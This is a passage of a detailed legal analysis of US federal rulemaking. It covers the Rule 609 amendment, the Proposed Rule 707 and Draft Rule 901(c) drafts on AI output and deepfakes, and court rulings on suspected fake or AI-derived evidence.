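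Even the vocabulary can differ between sets of rules. A related proposal on electronic filing by people without lawyers calls them "self-represented" in the Criminal Rules and "unrepresented" in the other sets. The bankruptcy version refers to individuals rather than "parties", so that small businesses don't conclude they can go to court without a lawyer.

Committees also spend time collecting information. Carrington wrote that the Judicial Conference sought the creation of the Federal Judicial Center in 1967 because it hoped the Center's data would improve the rules. Long projects tend to involve more research than short ones, but this may be because committees usually commission studies when they are already unsure what to do. In electronic discovery, the 2001 study probably delayed the rules more by reporting reassuring findings than by taking time to complete.

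Waiting for case law has a clearer effect on how long rulemaking takes. Four years passed before the evidence committee published its first amendment on experts, and it spent most of that time letting courts gain experience with *Daubert*. The wait also gave the committee conflicting decisions to work from, which made the problem easier to define.

More time would have been less useful for Rule 609. As Furman reported in May 2026, the committee reviewed the case law and concluded that many trial judges were misapplying the rule's test. Nothing suggested that the courts would correct this themselves. In *Luce v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a defendant can appeal a decision to admit a past conviction under the rule only if he testifies. Many defendants choose not to testify when a judge rules that their conviction can be admitted, so appeals courts seldom get the chance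 to correct that ruling.

Disagreement within the committees fits the table better than any other explanation. The uncontroversial rules on certificates moved quickly. For the 2006 discovery rules and the 2023 amendment on experts, the committees spent much of the time trying to reach agreement.

Public opposition has had much less effect on timing, since most of it arrives after a proposal is published. Hostile comments on the old-documents proposal changed it substantially but did not delay it.

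It is harder to tell how much the 1988 requirements for open meetings and public records slowed rulemaking, because every project in the table came after them. The earlier history gives little support to the idea that they caused the delay. Chief Justice Earl Warren appointed the drafters of the original Evidence Rules in 1965. They worked without those requirements, but their rules still took ten years to become law, partly because Congress rewrote them.

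Organized lobbying is also older than the 1988 law. Carrington dated the political pressure on rulemaking to the 1970s and described how businesses came to challenge the procedures that let private citizens sue them. Outside groups can speed up a project as well as slow it down. Lawyers for Civil Justice campaigned for the 2023 amendment on experts, and the threat of legislation pushed the committee toward the one in 2000.

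Committees' reluctance to amend the same rule twice in a few years seems to affect the form of a proposal more than its timing. When the evidence committee considered AI output, it decided against changing Rule 702, partly because it had amended that rule in 2023. It wrote a separate rule instead and published it after less study than most of the rules in the table. The civil rules committee has been less reluctant, with major amendments to the discovery rules in 1993, 2000, 2006 and 2015.

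### The late objection to Rule 609

A proposal can also run into trouble after the committees finish their work, as the one on Rule 609 did. Suppose a man on trial for robbery was convicted of another robbery six years ago. Under the rule, if he testifies, the judge may let the prosecutor mention the old conviction only if its value in judging his honesty outweighs the unfair harm to his defense. Jurors may still treat it as evidence that he commits robberies rather than that he lies. If he chooses not to testify to avoid this, they never hear his side from him.

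Bellin (2024), the written version of an October 2023 presentation to the evidence committee, proposed abolishing the rule. The committee decided to keep the part that automatically admits convictions for crimes of dishonesty. It agreed to consider eliminating the rest, according to its April 2024 agenda for the Judicial Conference. That spring, six months after the presentation, it rejected this idea too and took up a narrower version, under which a conviction's value would have to "substantially" outweigh the harm (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025).

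The adverb drew very little public opposition. Of 15 comments, 14 strongly supported the amendment, including those from the Federal Magistrate Judges Association and the American College of Trial Lawyers. The other objected only to a secondary change, which would measure a conviction's age up to the first day of trial. On May 7, 2026, the evidence committee approved the amendment 7 to 2, with the Justice Department in favor. In June, the Standing Committee approved it unanimously and recommended it to the Judicial Conference. Shapiro attended the June meeting on behalf of the Deputy Attorney General.

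Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag* reported that by October the Executive Committee, the Conference's senior executive arm, had intervened and the Justice Department had abruptly withdrawn its support for the amendment. There appears to be no official explanation for either decision.

The department's change of mind would not have altered the result in May, because the vote would still have been 6 to 3. The Judicial Conference's Executive Committee is a bigger obstacle, because proposed rules go through the Conference to reach the Supreme Court.

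The Executive Committee had already stopped another rule that year. In September 2025 the Conference approved new disclosure requirements for groups that file amicus briefs, which are arguments from people or organizations outside a case. A group would have had to name recent members who gave more than $100 toward a brief. After the rule had gone to the Supreme Court, the committee objected that it could invade members' privacy and discourage them from contributing.

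The rulemakers withdrew the amendments in March 2026 and removed the provision. Bloomberg Government's *Judicial Panel Trims Amicus Rule Change After Privacy Worries* reported that Judge Carl Nichols, a member of the appellate rules committee, also doubted that the provision addressed a known problem. The committee decided against another round of public comment. Even so, this small correction delayed the rule by a year. The rule missed its May 2026 deadline and can now take effect no earlier than December 2027.

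A compromise on Rule 609 would be harder, since the amendment's main change is a single word. The committees could drop the word and keep only the new way of measuring a conviction's age, but that would abandon the project's purpose. The Conference could also let the amendment lapse. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date*. If a revised amendment followed the same path as the amicus rule, it would go to the Conference in September 2027 and take effect in December 2028, about 11 years after the evidence committee first considered the subject.

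### Does the extra time produce better rules?

Supporters of the process value what the committees learn and the trust they earn by working in public. Marcus thought the 1988 law's effects were mainly good, despite the extra scrutiny it brought. In a 2010 conference essay, Carrington credited the drafting of the 1938 Civil Rules with "transparency, disinterest, access to advice and empirical data", and with some accountability to all three branches. The 1938 rules committee finished its draft in about two years, so these qualities do not necessarily require a decade.

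The work on taxpayer numbers supports taking time to do research. Wyden suggested redacting the last four digits, which lawyers could leave visible. The Federal Judicial Center studied public court records and found that most of the unredacted Social Security numbers were in exhibits and attachments. The draft now states that the redaction rules cover those documents. A quick rule in 2022 might have hidden four more digits in the main filings without addressing the more serious problem in exhibits and attachments.

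Data can also help committees recognize exaggerated complaints. Carrington recalled businesses' claims that a flood of lawsuits was hurting them. Pending civil cases in federal trial courts did rise, from 74,395 in 1965 to 254,114 in 1985, but much of the growth came from prisoners and other people without lawyers. By 1980 the evidence also indicated that excessive discovery was largely a problem in big commercial cases, where lawyers billed heavily for their time. Carrington was a critic of the business campaign, but these figures would still have given a committee good reason to doubt the broader claims.

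Some of the most useful information, however, arrives after a proposed rule is published. The evidence committee learned from public comments how much asbestos and abuse victims depended on old documents. That is a reason to have a comment period, but not to spend several years studying a proposal first. Long study does not guarantee a good rule either. The 2006 provision on routinely deleted data followed ten years of work, and a lawyer at the Fordham conference had seen its weakness before the committee published it.

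The legitimacy argument looks weaker after the objection to the Rule 609 amendment. The evidence committee debated the amendment in open meetings, invited comments and recorded its reasons. The body that later intervened does not have to meet in public, because the 1988 open-meeting requirement covers only the rules committees. Opponents of the amendment may have had good arguments, but its supporters had no chance to answer them in the public process.

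Stephen Burbank and Sean Farhang, in *Rights and Retrenchment* (2017), questioned how disinterested the committees are. They found that federal judges had come to dominate the civil rules committee, and that its practicing lawyers increasingly represented businesses. But they also found that the openness of the rulemaking process made bold changes hard, and that people who wanted to restrict private lawsuits had more success at the Supreme Court. If they are right, slow rulemaking protects whoever benefits from the existing rules, which could be plaintiffs or companies depending on the dispute.

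### What the delay costs

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why late regulation is hard to avoid. While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and change is hard. The 1998 cutoff for old documents fits this account. The committee could adopt it easily because hardly anyone yet relied on old digital files in court, but it had to act without knowing whether those files would cause trouble.

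Unlike the regulation Collingridge had in mind, court rules mostly do not control the technology. Judges must also decide disputes under whatever rules exist, so a gap in the rules seldom leaves the parties without an answer. The bigger problem is that another court may give a different answer. Courts differed on the cost of searching backup tapes before 2006, and on the penalties for carelessly losing emails until 2015.

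Many delays came from substantive disagreements that a faster calendar would not have resolved. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* cited "snail-paced policymaking" as a difficulty for the AI project, along with the burden on litigators and the problem of defining AI. Meeting four times a year would help a committee discuss a definition sooner, but its members would still have to agree on one.

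Delay is most harmful when nobody can undo its effects. The 2023 amendment on experts took effect 14 years after the National Research Council's 2009 report on forensic science. Defendants convicted on overstated forensic evidence in the meantime generally could not use the new rule to reopen their cases. A defendant who did not testify because of a mistaken ruling under Rule 609 could not appeal that ruling. By contrast, companies that had stored too much data could delete some of it after 2015.

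Slow committees can also lose influence to bodies that move faster, as they did to the Supreme Court in *Daubert*. In another 1993 case, the Court declined to require more detailed complaints in one category of civil rights suits and said that such a change should come through rulemaking. But in decisions in 2007 and 2009, the Court itself began to require complaints to include enough facts to make a claim plausible, without any amendment to the rule or public comment. Carrington cited the 1993 pleading decision as one of two in which the Court had recognized the merits of the rulemaking process, and he complained that the justices of 2010 sometimes overlooked those merits.

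## What have federal rulemakers done about AI-generated evidence?

The evidence committee took up AI in 2023 and has since written two draft rules, neither of which is close to taking effect. It published Proposed Rule 707 in August 2025, then decided in May 2026 that the text needed rewriting. It has never published Draft Rule 901(c), which it keeps in reserve. The committee heard from technology experts in Boston in October 2026, and by early November Law360 had reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

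### Unreliable output and deepfakes

Draft Rule 707 covers evidence that both sides agree came from an AI system, but whose accuracy they dispute. Draft Rule 901(c) covers alleged deepfakes, which one party offers as genuine and the other says are AI fabrications.

In the bakery case, the bakery might offer an AI program's estimate of when the flour spoiled. Nobody would dispute where the estimate came from, but it could be wrong, just as an expert's estimate could be. The bakery might also offer a voicemail in which the warehouse manager admits that the cooling failed. If the manager says he never left the message, the question is whether the voicemail is authentic.

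The committee began working on AI in October 2023, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review. It initially preferred to wait and see on deepfakes, and it has still not concluded that they need a rule. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, had proposed that judges rather than juries decide whether evidence is authentic, because studies were beginning to show that jurors cannot really detect deepfakes. She complained that the committee dismissed her idea "out of hand" at an October meeting (Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*). The committee later drafted a rule that gives judges much of the role she wanted, but only after a challenger produces some evidence of fakery.

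Members were more willing to make a rule about AI output. At the November 2024 meeting, Richard Sullivan, a federal appeals judge, said the technology seemed to be advancing faster than any witness's ability to explain how a machine learns. He added that such a system might still be reliable, but that a judge could not apply the usual *Daubert* analysis to it. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* quotes him as saying he was more confident that this problem needed a rule.

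In May 2025 the evidence committee voted 8 to 1 to seek public comment on Rule 707, as PYMNTS reported, and kept Draft Rule 901(c) on its agenda without publishing it. The Standing Committee approved publication of Rule 707 in June, after the evidence committee's leaders said they wanted to hear from outsiders, including people in the tech industry (Bloomberg Law, *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*, 2025). Furman later wrote that publication created no presumption that the rule would go forward, and that the committee hoped the comments would help it decide whether any rule was necessary.

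### The gap that Rule 707 was meant to close

Suppose a camera records a robbery, and a police officer uploads a still from the video to a facial recognition program. The program returns the defendant's driver's license photo with a similarity score of 96%. The officer knows how to run the search but not how the program compares faces. At trial, the prosecutor calls no expert and asks the officer what the program found.

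If a human examiner had compared the two faces and reached the same conclusion, the prosecutor would have had to satisfy Rule 702. But the officer is only repeating what appeared on the screen, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply. The prosecutor must still authenticate the result, which is much easier. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the prosecutor can offer evidence that the process "produces an accurate result", and the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could believe that evidence. A technician's certificate under Rule 902(13) might make even the officer's testimony unnecessary. A machine's match could therefore reach the jury more easily than a human examiner's.

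The draft of Rule 707 published in August 2025 applied to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert and that would have fallen under Rule 702 if a witness had testified to it. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements for expert testimony, which include sufficient data and reliable methods. The draft exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

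Under that text, the prosecutor would have to persuade the judge that the face match was more likely than not reliable. The defense could ask how often the program names the wrong person and whether anyone had tested it on images as blurred as this one. The committee wrote a separate rule partly because it thought a subdivision on machines would be too specific for Rule 702, which covers every kind of expert.

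### What the hearings and comments changed

When the committee met in November 2025, by video because of a government shutdown, it had received no comments on Rule 707. Five witnesses then testified at the first hearing, on January 15, 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) described the lawyers as skeptical. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule* (2026) listed 15 slots for January 29, most or all ten minutes long. The speakers included the American Civil Liberties Union and Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who had been involved in developing the rule from the beginning.

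The committee had 59 written comments by the February deadline. Only 3 supported the rule without reservation, while 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) put the total at more than 70 in its agenda for the May meeting, presumably because some arrived late. Some opponents thought any rule was premature, but many comments were about the wording.

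Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover faxes, emails and data copied from a phone. Capra had argued that courts would have the good sense to apply the rule only to output that approximates human thinking. The American Association for Justice (2026) was less confident, pointing out that the draft note's example of a simple scientific instrument, a mercury thermometer, is not a machine, and that a thermometer reading is very different from a Google Maps search. The published draft did not make clear how a judge should treat the many tools between those two.

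Other commenters wanted the rule itself to require notice before trial, which the published version had mentioned only in the committee note. A defendant who learns about a face match on the morning of trial has no time to find someone who can test the program. Some commenters proposed a joint project with the civil and criminal rules committees, whose rules already govern what the parties must disclose before trial.

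The link to Rule 702 was also contentious. In testimony included in a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness objected that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to fit models and algorithms. The witness urged members to write separate standards for machines, even if this took longer. Capra answered that parties often present AI output through an expert, so separate standards would subject the same output to two different tests. This seems right. If the separate standards applied only when there was no expert, a party could choose the easier test by deciding whether to call one.

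The hardest question was whether a party should ever be allowed to use AI output without an expert to vouch for the system. Some commenters said never, while others thought unbiased tests could show that a program works, and a few expected future systems to validate themselves. Several critics feared that parties would use Rule 707 to introduce AI evidence without an expert, the opposite of what the committee intended. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, praised the rule's goals but predicted that its text would encourage unreliable evidence.

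### The May 2026 redraft

Capra prepared three new versions for the May 7 meeting. They differed mainly in what they required from an expert:

| Version | Must an expert persuade the judge? | Must an expert testify at trial? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | No |
| Two | Ordinarily | No |
| Three | Yes | Yes |

Members preferred Version Two. Version Three would have given the other side someone to cross-examine, but it would have left Rule 707 with almost nothing to do, because Rule 702 already applies whenever an expert testifies. Version Two has five clauses:

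- **Clause (a)** covers "a product of artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated. It writes out the four requirements of Rule 702 instead of referring to them.
- **Clause (b)** says that admissibility "ordinarily requires the proponent to provide an expert" who can explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may rely on other proof of reliability, such as convincing validation tests.
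- **Clause (c)** requires reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair opportunity to respond. It sets no fixed period.
- **Clause (d)** exempts facts that a judge may accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them, a practice called judicial notice. Capra's example was a distance from Google Maps, which courts already accept this way. The exemption for simple scientific instruments is gone.
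- **Clause (e)** defines artificial intelligence in words taken from a 2020 statute, as a machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

The definition would still cover a lot of ordinary software. Much of the narrowing comes from clause (a), which limits the rule to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The rule would not cover the bakery's temperature log, because a temperature reading is not an opinion, but it would cover an AI estimate of when the flour spoiled.

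Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, made a similar distinction about Cellebrite, a tool that police use to examine phones. She argued that a straight copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but if police feed the contents into an AI tool that infers the owner's key contacts, the result is an opinion and should face the same test as an expert's. Roth added that under the present rules a judge could admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness without scrutinizing it under Rule 702.

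Shapiro said the Justice Department would rather have no Rule 707. She noted that the draft's definition of AI differed from the department's, and that many tools now common in court combine AI with other technology. She also thought judicial notice was too subjective to protect established tools from challenge. Roth expected some uncertainty until courts settled on which technologies qualified.

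### The face match under the redraft

The prosecutor would first have to tell the defense that the face match was coming, early enough for the defense to investigate it. Before trial, the judge would normally expect to hear from an expert who understands the program. The draft committee note suggests what to ask, including:

1. Do the program's training data represent the population involved in the case?
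2. Has anyone validated the program in similar conditions? Tests on passport photos say little about a dim image from a ceiling camera.
3. What records does the system keep, and can someone reproduce or audit the result?
4. Have people independent of the developer evaluated it, and can the defense get access to it?
5. Has the defense received as much information as it would about a human expert's conclusion?

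According to the note, the judge should usually exclude the program's result if nobody can explain how the program reached it. The prosecutor can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developer trained the program and by producing studies that show a low error rate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had already planned to add similar advice on validation in its December 2025 report. This advice matters a great deal for facial recognition, because modern programs learn to compare faces from examples and their developers often cannot say why two images matched. For those programs, the ruling would probably depend on the error rate and on how closely the tests resembled the case.

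Roth read "provide an expert" as allowing a written statement in place of live testimony, so a prosecutor who satisfied the judge could still leave the expert out of the trial. The jury might then hear only from the officer, and the defense would have no knowledgeable witness to cross-examine. The defense could call its own expert or point to contradictory results from the same program. The note suggests judges consider warning jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. That is a fairly weak remedy if the jury has already seen a 96% score.

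The redraft also addresses the overlap with Rule 901(b)(9), which mentions accuracy even though it is only an authentication rule. In an October 2025 memo, Capra had discussed abolishing that provision but warned that this could have unintended consequences for simpler machine evidence. Under the new note, evidence that meets Rule 707 automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), but not vice versa.

Members agreed that these changes were substantial enough to need another round of public comment. The public had not had a chance to respond to the presumption in favor of an expert, the notice clause or the definition of AI. But the committee did not ask to republish the rule in 2026. Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, suggested that technology experts and lawyers examine the draft first, and the evidence committee agreed unanimously to take it up again in the fall. Proskauer's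 timeline attributes the delay to the Standing Committee's June meeting, but the evidence committee had decided on it a month earlier.

### How Draft Rule 901(c) would test a disputed recording

Under the present rules, the bakery could authenticate the manager's voicemail by having a former colleague testify that the voice is his, though a good voice clone would fool the colleague. The voicemail would go to the jury if a reasonable jury could believe the colleague, even if the judge thought the recording was probably fake.

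Draft Rule 901(c) would add a two-step test for items that a party says generative AI has fabricated, in whole or in part:

1. **The challenger goes first.** The warehouse company must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the voicemail is a fabrication. If it only asserts that the recording is fake, the ordinary rule applies.
2. **The burden then moves to the party offering the item.** The bakery must convince the judge that the voicemail is more likely than not authentic. If the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that it is genuine, the jury never hears it.

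Suppose the company shows that the manager's phone made no call at the stated time, and that the bakery has only a copy of the audio file, created two weeks later. That might well be enough for the first step. According to the draft note, the colleague's testimony would not ordinarily be enough for the second, because a person who knows the voice can honestly mistake a fake for a real recording. The bakery would need stronger evidence, such as the original message on the phone company's server. If the judge admitted the voicemail, the company could still argue to the jury that it was fake, just as a defendant can still tell jurors that an admitted confession was coerced.

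The test would apply to documents, images and recordings, including those that are normally self-authenticating under Rule 902, such as newspapers. A challenger would have to give notice before trial unless the judge waived the requirement. Capra told the committee that the draft would have changed the results in two recent cases. In New York, an appeals court excluded a video as a possible deepfake, and a dissenting judge objected that the majority was making parties prove in every case that their evidence was not fake. A federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge.

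### Is the first step too easy or too hard?

Committee members disagreed about how much a party would have to show at the first step. Furman thought a criminal defendant might meet it with a sworn statement that he was not the person in the government's video. If so, almost any defendant willing to swear to that could force the prosecution to meet the higher standard. Capra replied that the judge would have to find the statement sufficient, and that a bare claim would not be enough.

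Shapiro had the opposite worry. If AI fabrications are undetectable, she asked, how could anyone ever produce evidence of one? Capra acknowledged the difficulty but said there would often be other signs, such as which device the item came from. In a memo of September 15, 2026, he proposed listing some in the committee note:

- missing or odd metadata;
- inconsistent timestamps;
- unexplained edits or compression marks;
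- a copy offered without the original file;
- gaps in the record of who held the item;
- audio or synchronization glitches;
- known use of generative AI tools by the party offering the item;
- independent evidence that contradicts it.

Markus Brinsa, an AI commentator who read the committee's materials, observed in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) that at most two of the eight are things a person could see or hear in the item itself. The others depend on the file's history, so the list answers part of Shapiro's question but helps only a challenger who can get that history. In a civil case, the warehouse company could ask for the original file in discovery. A defendant with few resources may not know what to request or have anyone to examine the file.

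Members also questioned why the test should apply only to generative AI. Courts have long dealt with forged signatures and edited photographs, and one member was not convinced that deepfakes were materially different. Furman answered that deepfakes are very easy to make, very hard to detect and unusually persuasive as audio or video. He asked whether the rule should cover all alleged fakes, which would remove the need to define generative AI. Capra was reluctant because this would disrupt the law for evidence such as social media posts, where courts have settled on the lower standard.

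The notice requirement may not work equally for both sides in criminal cases. Shapiro predicted that judges would routinely excuse defendants from it, because they do not want to reveal their trial strategy, and that prosecutors might have to stop a trial to find an expert. Another member imagined the defense playing, without warning, a fabricated video of a government witness. Capra suggested that the government would have less protection against such a video under the present rules than under Draft Rule 901(c).

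Shapiro also asked about cases in which the government offers AI-generated images of child abuse as proof of the crime. Capra thought the draft already did not cover such cases, since nobody would be presenting the images as real. By September the working draft made clear that it did not apply when a party offers a deepfake to prove that it is a deepfake.

### The decision to keep it in reserve

The committee has held back Draft Rule 901(c) because judges have reported few deepfake disputes. Only 15 of the 931 who answered a Federal Judicial Center survey in 2026 had dealt with one. The committee planned to perfect the wording and have it ready in case disputes became more common. PYMNTS quoted Capra as saying it was better to have "something in the bullpen as it were rather than nothing". UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* reports that in 2025 members also saw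 less need for public comments on deepfakes.

A finished draft would save less time than this suggests, because it could shorten only the period of study before publication. Furman told the committee in May 2026 that the rule could not take effect until December 2028, even if the committee published the draft that summer.

He raised the possibility of publishing it anyway, to find out what was happening in courtrooms and how best to define generative AI. René Valladares, the federal public defender on the committee, favored this and saw no harm in it. Another member objected that the committee normally publishes a proposal when it is ready to change a rule, and that the public might misunderstand a draft released to gather information. Yet the committee had published Rule 707 a year earlier partly to gather information, and the comments had led to a better draft.

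Because members were so divided, Furman proposed a small conference at the fall meeting instead and accepted that this would add another year. The committee had already held two symposia on AI, but members saw those as mainly educational. This time they wanted to hear from lawyers who could say whether deepfakes were turning up in their cases, and from experts who could comment on the actual text. Dever said that deliberation was "a feature and not a bug" of the process. Holding both drafts until the fall would also let the committee publish them together.

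### The October 2026 meeting in Boston

Before the meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice sent the committee *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The group wanted the committee to consider whether the two rules were necessary before discussing how to write them.

The committee met on October 15 and began with a panel on deepfakes. Brinsa's account has the fullest description of what two industry representatives said. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and that she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting them. Companies can put hidden watermarks in the images their systems produce, but each company uses its own watermark, so there is no universal check. She expected watermarks to improve but never become completely reliable. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people cannot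 tell media made by recent models from real media, and that the fakes take little money or time to make.

International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) was typical in leading with the companies' warning. Anderson and Norder both work on labeling AI content, so they know the weaknesses of the available tools. But Anderson's view of future detection methods is a prediction, and the committee also heard from other panelists, including a digital forensics expert who testifies in court, a litigation support specialist from the federal defenders, the image forensics researcher Hany Farid, the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian, and James Horan of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

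If Anderson is right, both sides of the committee's argument get some support. Jurors who cannot recognize a fake by watching it need help, which is why Capra wants to give judges a larger role. But judges cannot do so either. Capra has argued that judges will improve with experience, since they see many cases and a juror usually sees one. That experience would help them evaluate phone records and file histories more than the images themselves. Brinsa worries that courts will come to depend on records of how a file was made, which often belong to a private company.

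The committee does not appear to have announced a decision on either draft. Five days after the meeting, Brinsa reported no vote and described Draft Rule 901(c) as a working draft that the committee had not approved. Law360's report suggests the committee may shelve the project, which would not be a formal decision to drop it. The redraft of Rule 707 still needs permission for a second round of comment, and Draft Rule 901(c) has not yet gone out for comment.

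The evidence committee's report for the Standing Committee's January 5, 2027 meeting should include the official account. The evidence committee could shelve both drafts without voting to reject them, by not asking at its spring meeting to publish either one.

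## Can the existing rules cope with AI-generated evidence?

Judges have so far coped with clumsy deepfakes and with baseless claims that genuine recordings are fake. They have also used the rule on expert testimony to exclude AI calculations that an expert could not explain. The existing rules are weaker when no expert vouches for an AI system's output, and when a fake is good enough to fool a witness who knows the person in it. Nobody knows how common either situation is.

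### How often judges see deepfake disputes

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center sent a survey to every federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge, and to the judges of two specialized trial courts, and 931 (45%) responded. Fifteen judges said that a party in one of their cases had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Ten of them had seen only one such challenge in 2024 and 2025. Most of the challenges arose in civil cases, according to the Center's memo in the May 2026 agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules.

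Among judges who had never faced a challenge, 82% said they would require the challenger to make an initial showing before they looked into it. Of those who described what they would want, 42% mentioned some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and 35% a reasoned argument. Only 3% would insist on an expert. Of the 17 judges who had dealt with a challenge, eight had required an initial showing and nine had not, though two of the 17 had skipped the question about whether they had seen a challenge. Five of the 15 who said they had seen one wanted to amend the authenticity rules, compared with 55% of the judges without experience, but 15 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

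The survey counted challenges, so it missed any fake that nobody questioned. It also left out state judges, who hear most family and criminal cases. A challenge also doesn't mean that the item was fake. The researchers could trace four of the judges' examples in court records, and one was an argument about whether a lawyer could show the jury a zoomed-in clip. In another, the challenger's expert report arrived too late for the judge to consider it. The researchers found no sign of a dispute on the docket for a third.

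In the fourth and far more serious example, from Texas, an informant gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explaining why. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details came out in open court only at the sentencing in January 2026. A judge cited this case when asked about deepfakes, but the Center's memo does not establish that the informant used AI. No judge in the dismissed case ruled on whether the evidence was authentic, so a search of published rulings would not have found this example.

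Erica Yew, a state judge in California, told NBC News that she thought AI fakes were much more common in court than public reports suggested. She knew of no central place where judges could record them.

### Rulings on suspected fakes

| Case | Dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, California state court, 2025 | Plaintiffs offered videos of a witness that looked artificial | Judge found them fake and dismissed the case |
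| *State v. Amyda*, Iowa state court, 2026 | Defendant said a video of sexual abuse might be a deepfake | Admitted |
| *DeMissie v. Ford*, Nevada federal court, 2026 | Plaintiff said police and casino footage contained words he never spoke | Judge found no alteration |
| *United States v. Martinez*, California federal court, 2026 | Defendant said wiretap recordings were fabricated and asked to inspect the equipment | Request denied |
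| *Burnley v. Valentin*, Virginia federal court, 2026 | Defendant said a recorded phone call was a deepfake | Authenticated |
| *Matter of M.S.*, New York's highest court, 2026 | Videos appeared to show an adult abusing a child | Excluded, 4 to 3 |

Of these, *Mendones* is the only one in which a court found that a party had offered an AI fake. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared two videos with a genuine one of the same witness and found that the voice in the fakes was flat and the mouth did not match the words. One file's metadata named an iPhone 6 as the camera, although the plaintiffs' account required features that only much newer phones have. Kolakowski dismissed the whole lawsuit, using her power to punish misconduct rather than the authentication rules. That may deter other litigants, but only if judges can recognize the fakes. She was suspicious of other exhibits in the case but wrote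 that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to check them.

In *Amyda* and *DeMissie*, unsupported accusations failed under the ordinary rules. The Iowa court called the defendant's theory "bare conjecture." The Nevada plaintiff relied on a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's footage. Defeating his weak argument took a lot of work. The police department provided a sworn statement, the casino paid for a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage in private.

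The defendants in *Amyda* and *Martinez* could still tell the jury that the recordings were fake. Capra thought this was a poor result in *Martinez*. He worries about the "liar's dividend," the advantage a dishonest person gains when people doubt genuine recordings because they know convincing fakes exist.

The New York and Virginia courts disagreed about how far to trust familiar kinds of proof. In *M.S.*, the room and furniture in the videos matched the real home. The majority gave this little weight because people who make deepfakes usually start with images of real places, and it noted that someone who had held the videos had technical skills. In *Burnley*, the judge held a hearing and then accepted the testimony of a witness who knew the defendant's voice. The New York court was applying state law, but the federal rules also do not settle how a credible deepfake claim should change the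 usual test.

An AI video can also be a problem when nobody is trying to deceive the court. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. At the sentencing, Pelkey's sister played a video in which an AI version of him said that it was AI, addressed Horcasitas and said it believed in forgiveness. The judge sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years. On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the manslaughter conviction but threw out the sentence because the judge had relied on the video, which the court found unreliable (Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026)). The court found no earlier Arizona decision on the subject. Neither of the federal committee's drafts would help with a similar video at a federal sentencing, where the Evidence Rules mostly do not apply.

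### Rulings on AI's calculations and conclusions

When a human expert relies on AI, judges already have a suitable test in Rule 702 or its state equivalent. In March 2025, a federal judge in Delaware excluded a damages expert who had used software to score the importance of patents but could not explain how it calculated the scores. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a federal judge in New York admitted an engineer's opinion that a log-splitting maul was badly designed. The engineer had asked ChatGPT to confirm his conclusion only after finishing his report, and the judge saw little risk that ChatGPT had affected his opinion. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, another federal court excluded an expert's declaration because he had not checked AI output that included invented citations.

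In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute over a trust, a New York state court looked more closely at how the tool behaved. An expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, but could not recall what he had typed or say what sources Copilot used. The court tried Copilot itself and got a different figure each time it entered the same question. When the judge asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, it replied that experts should verify them. The judge found nothing in the record to show that Copilot was reliable.

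Washington State still uses the Frye test. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a man charged with three murders wanted to show the jury a phone video that an editor had sharpened with AI software. The trial judge excluded the sharpened version because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method, though the original video was still available.

Results are less predictable without an expert. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman whose mail had gone missing posted an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her brother as a test, and it arrived. She then posted it to herself and traced it to Gafford's home. She could not explain how an AirTag works, but a federal appeals court held that her account met the "accurate result" standard of Rule 901(b)(9). The ruling seems sensible for an AirTag she had tested. Capra objects that the same low standard would apply to a much less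 reliable program.

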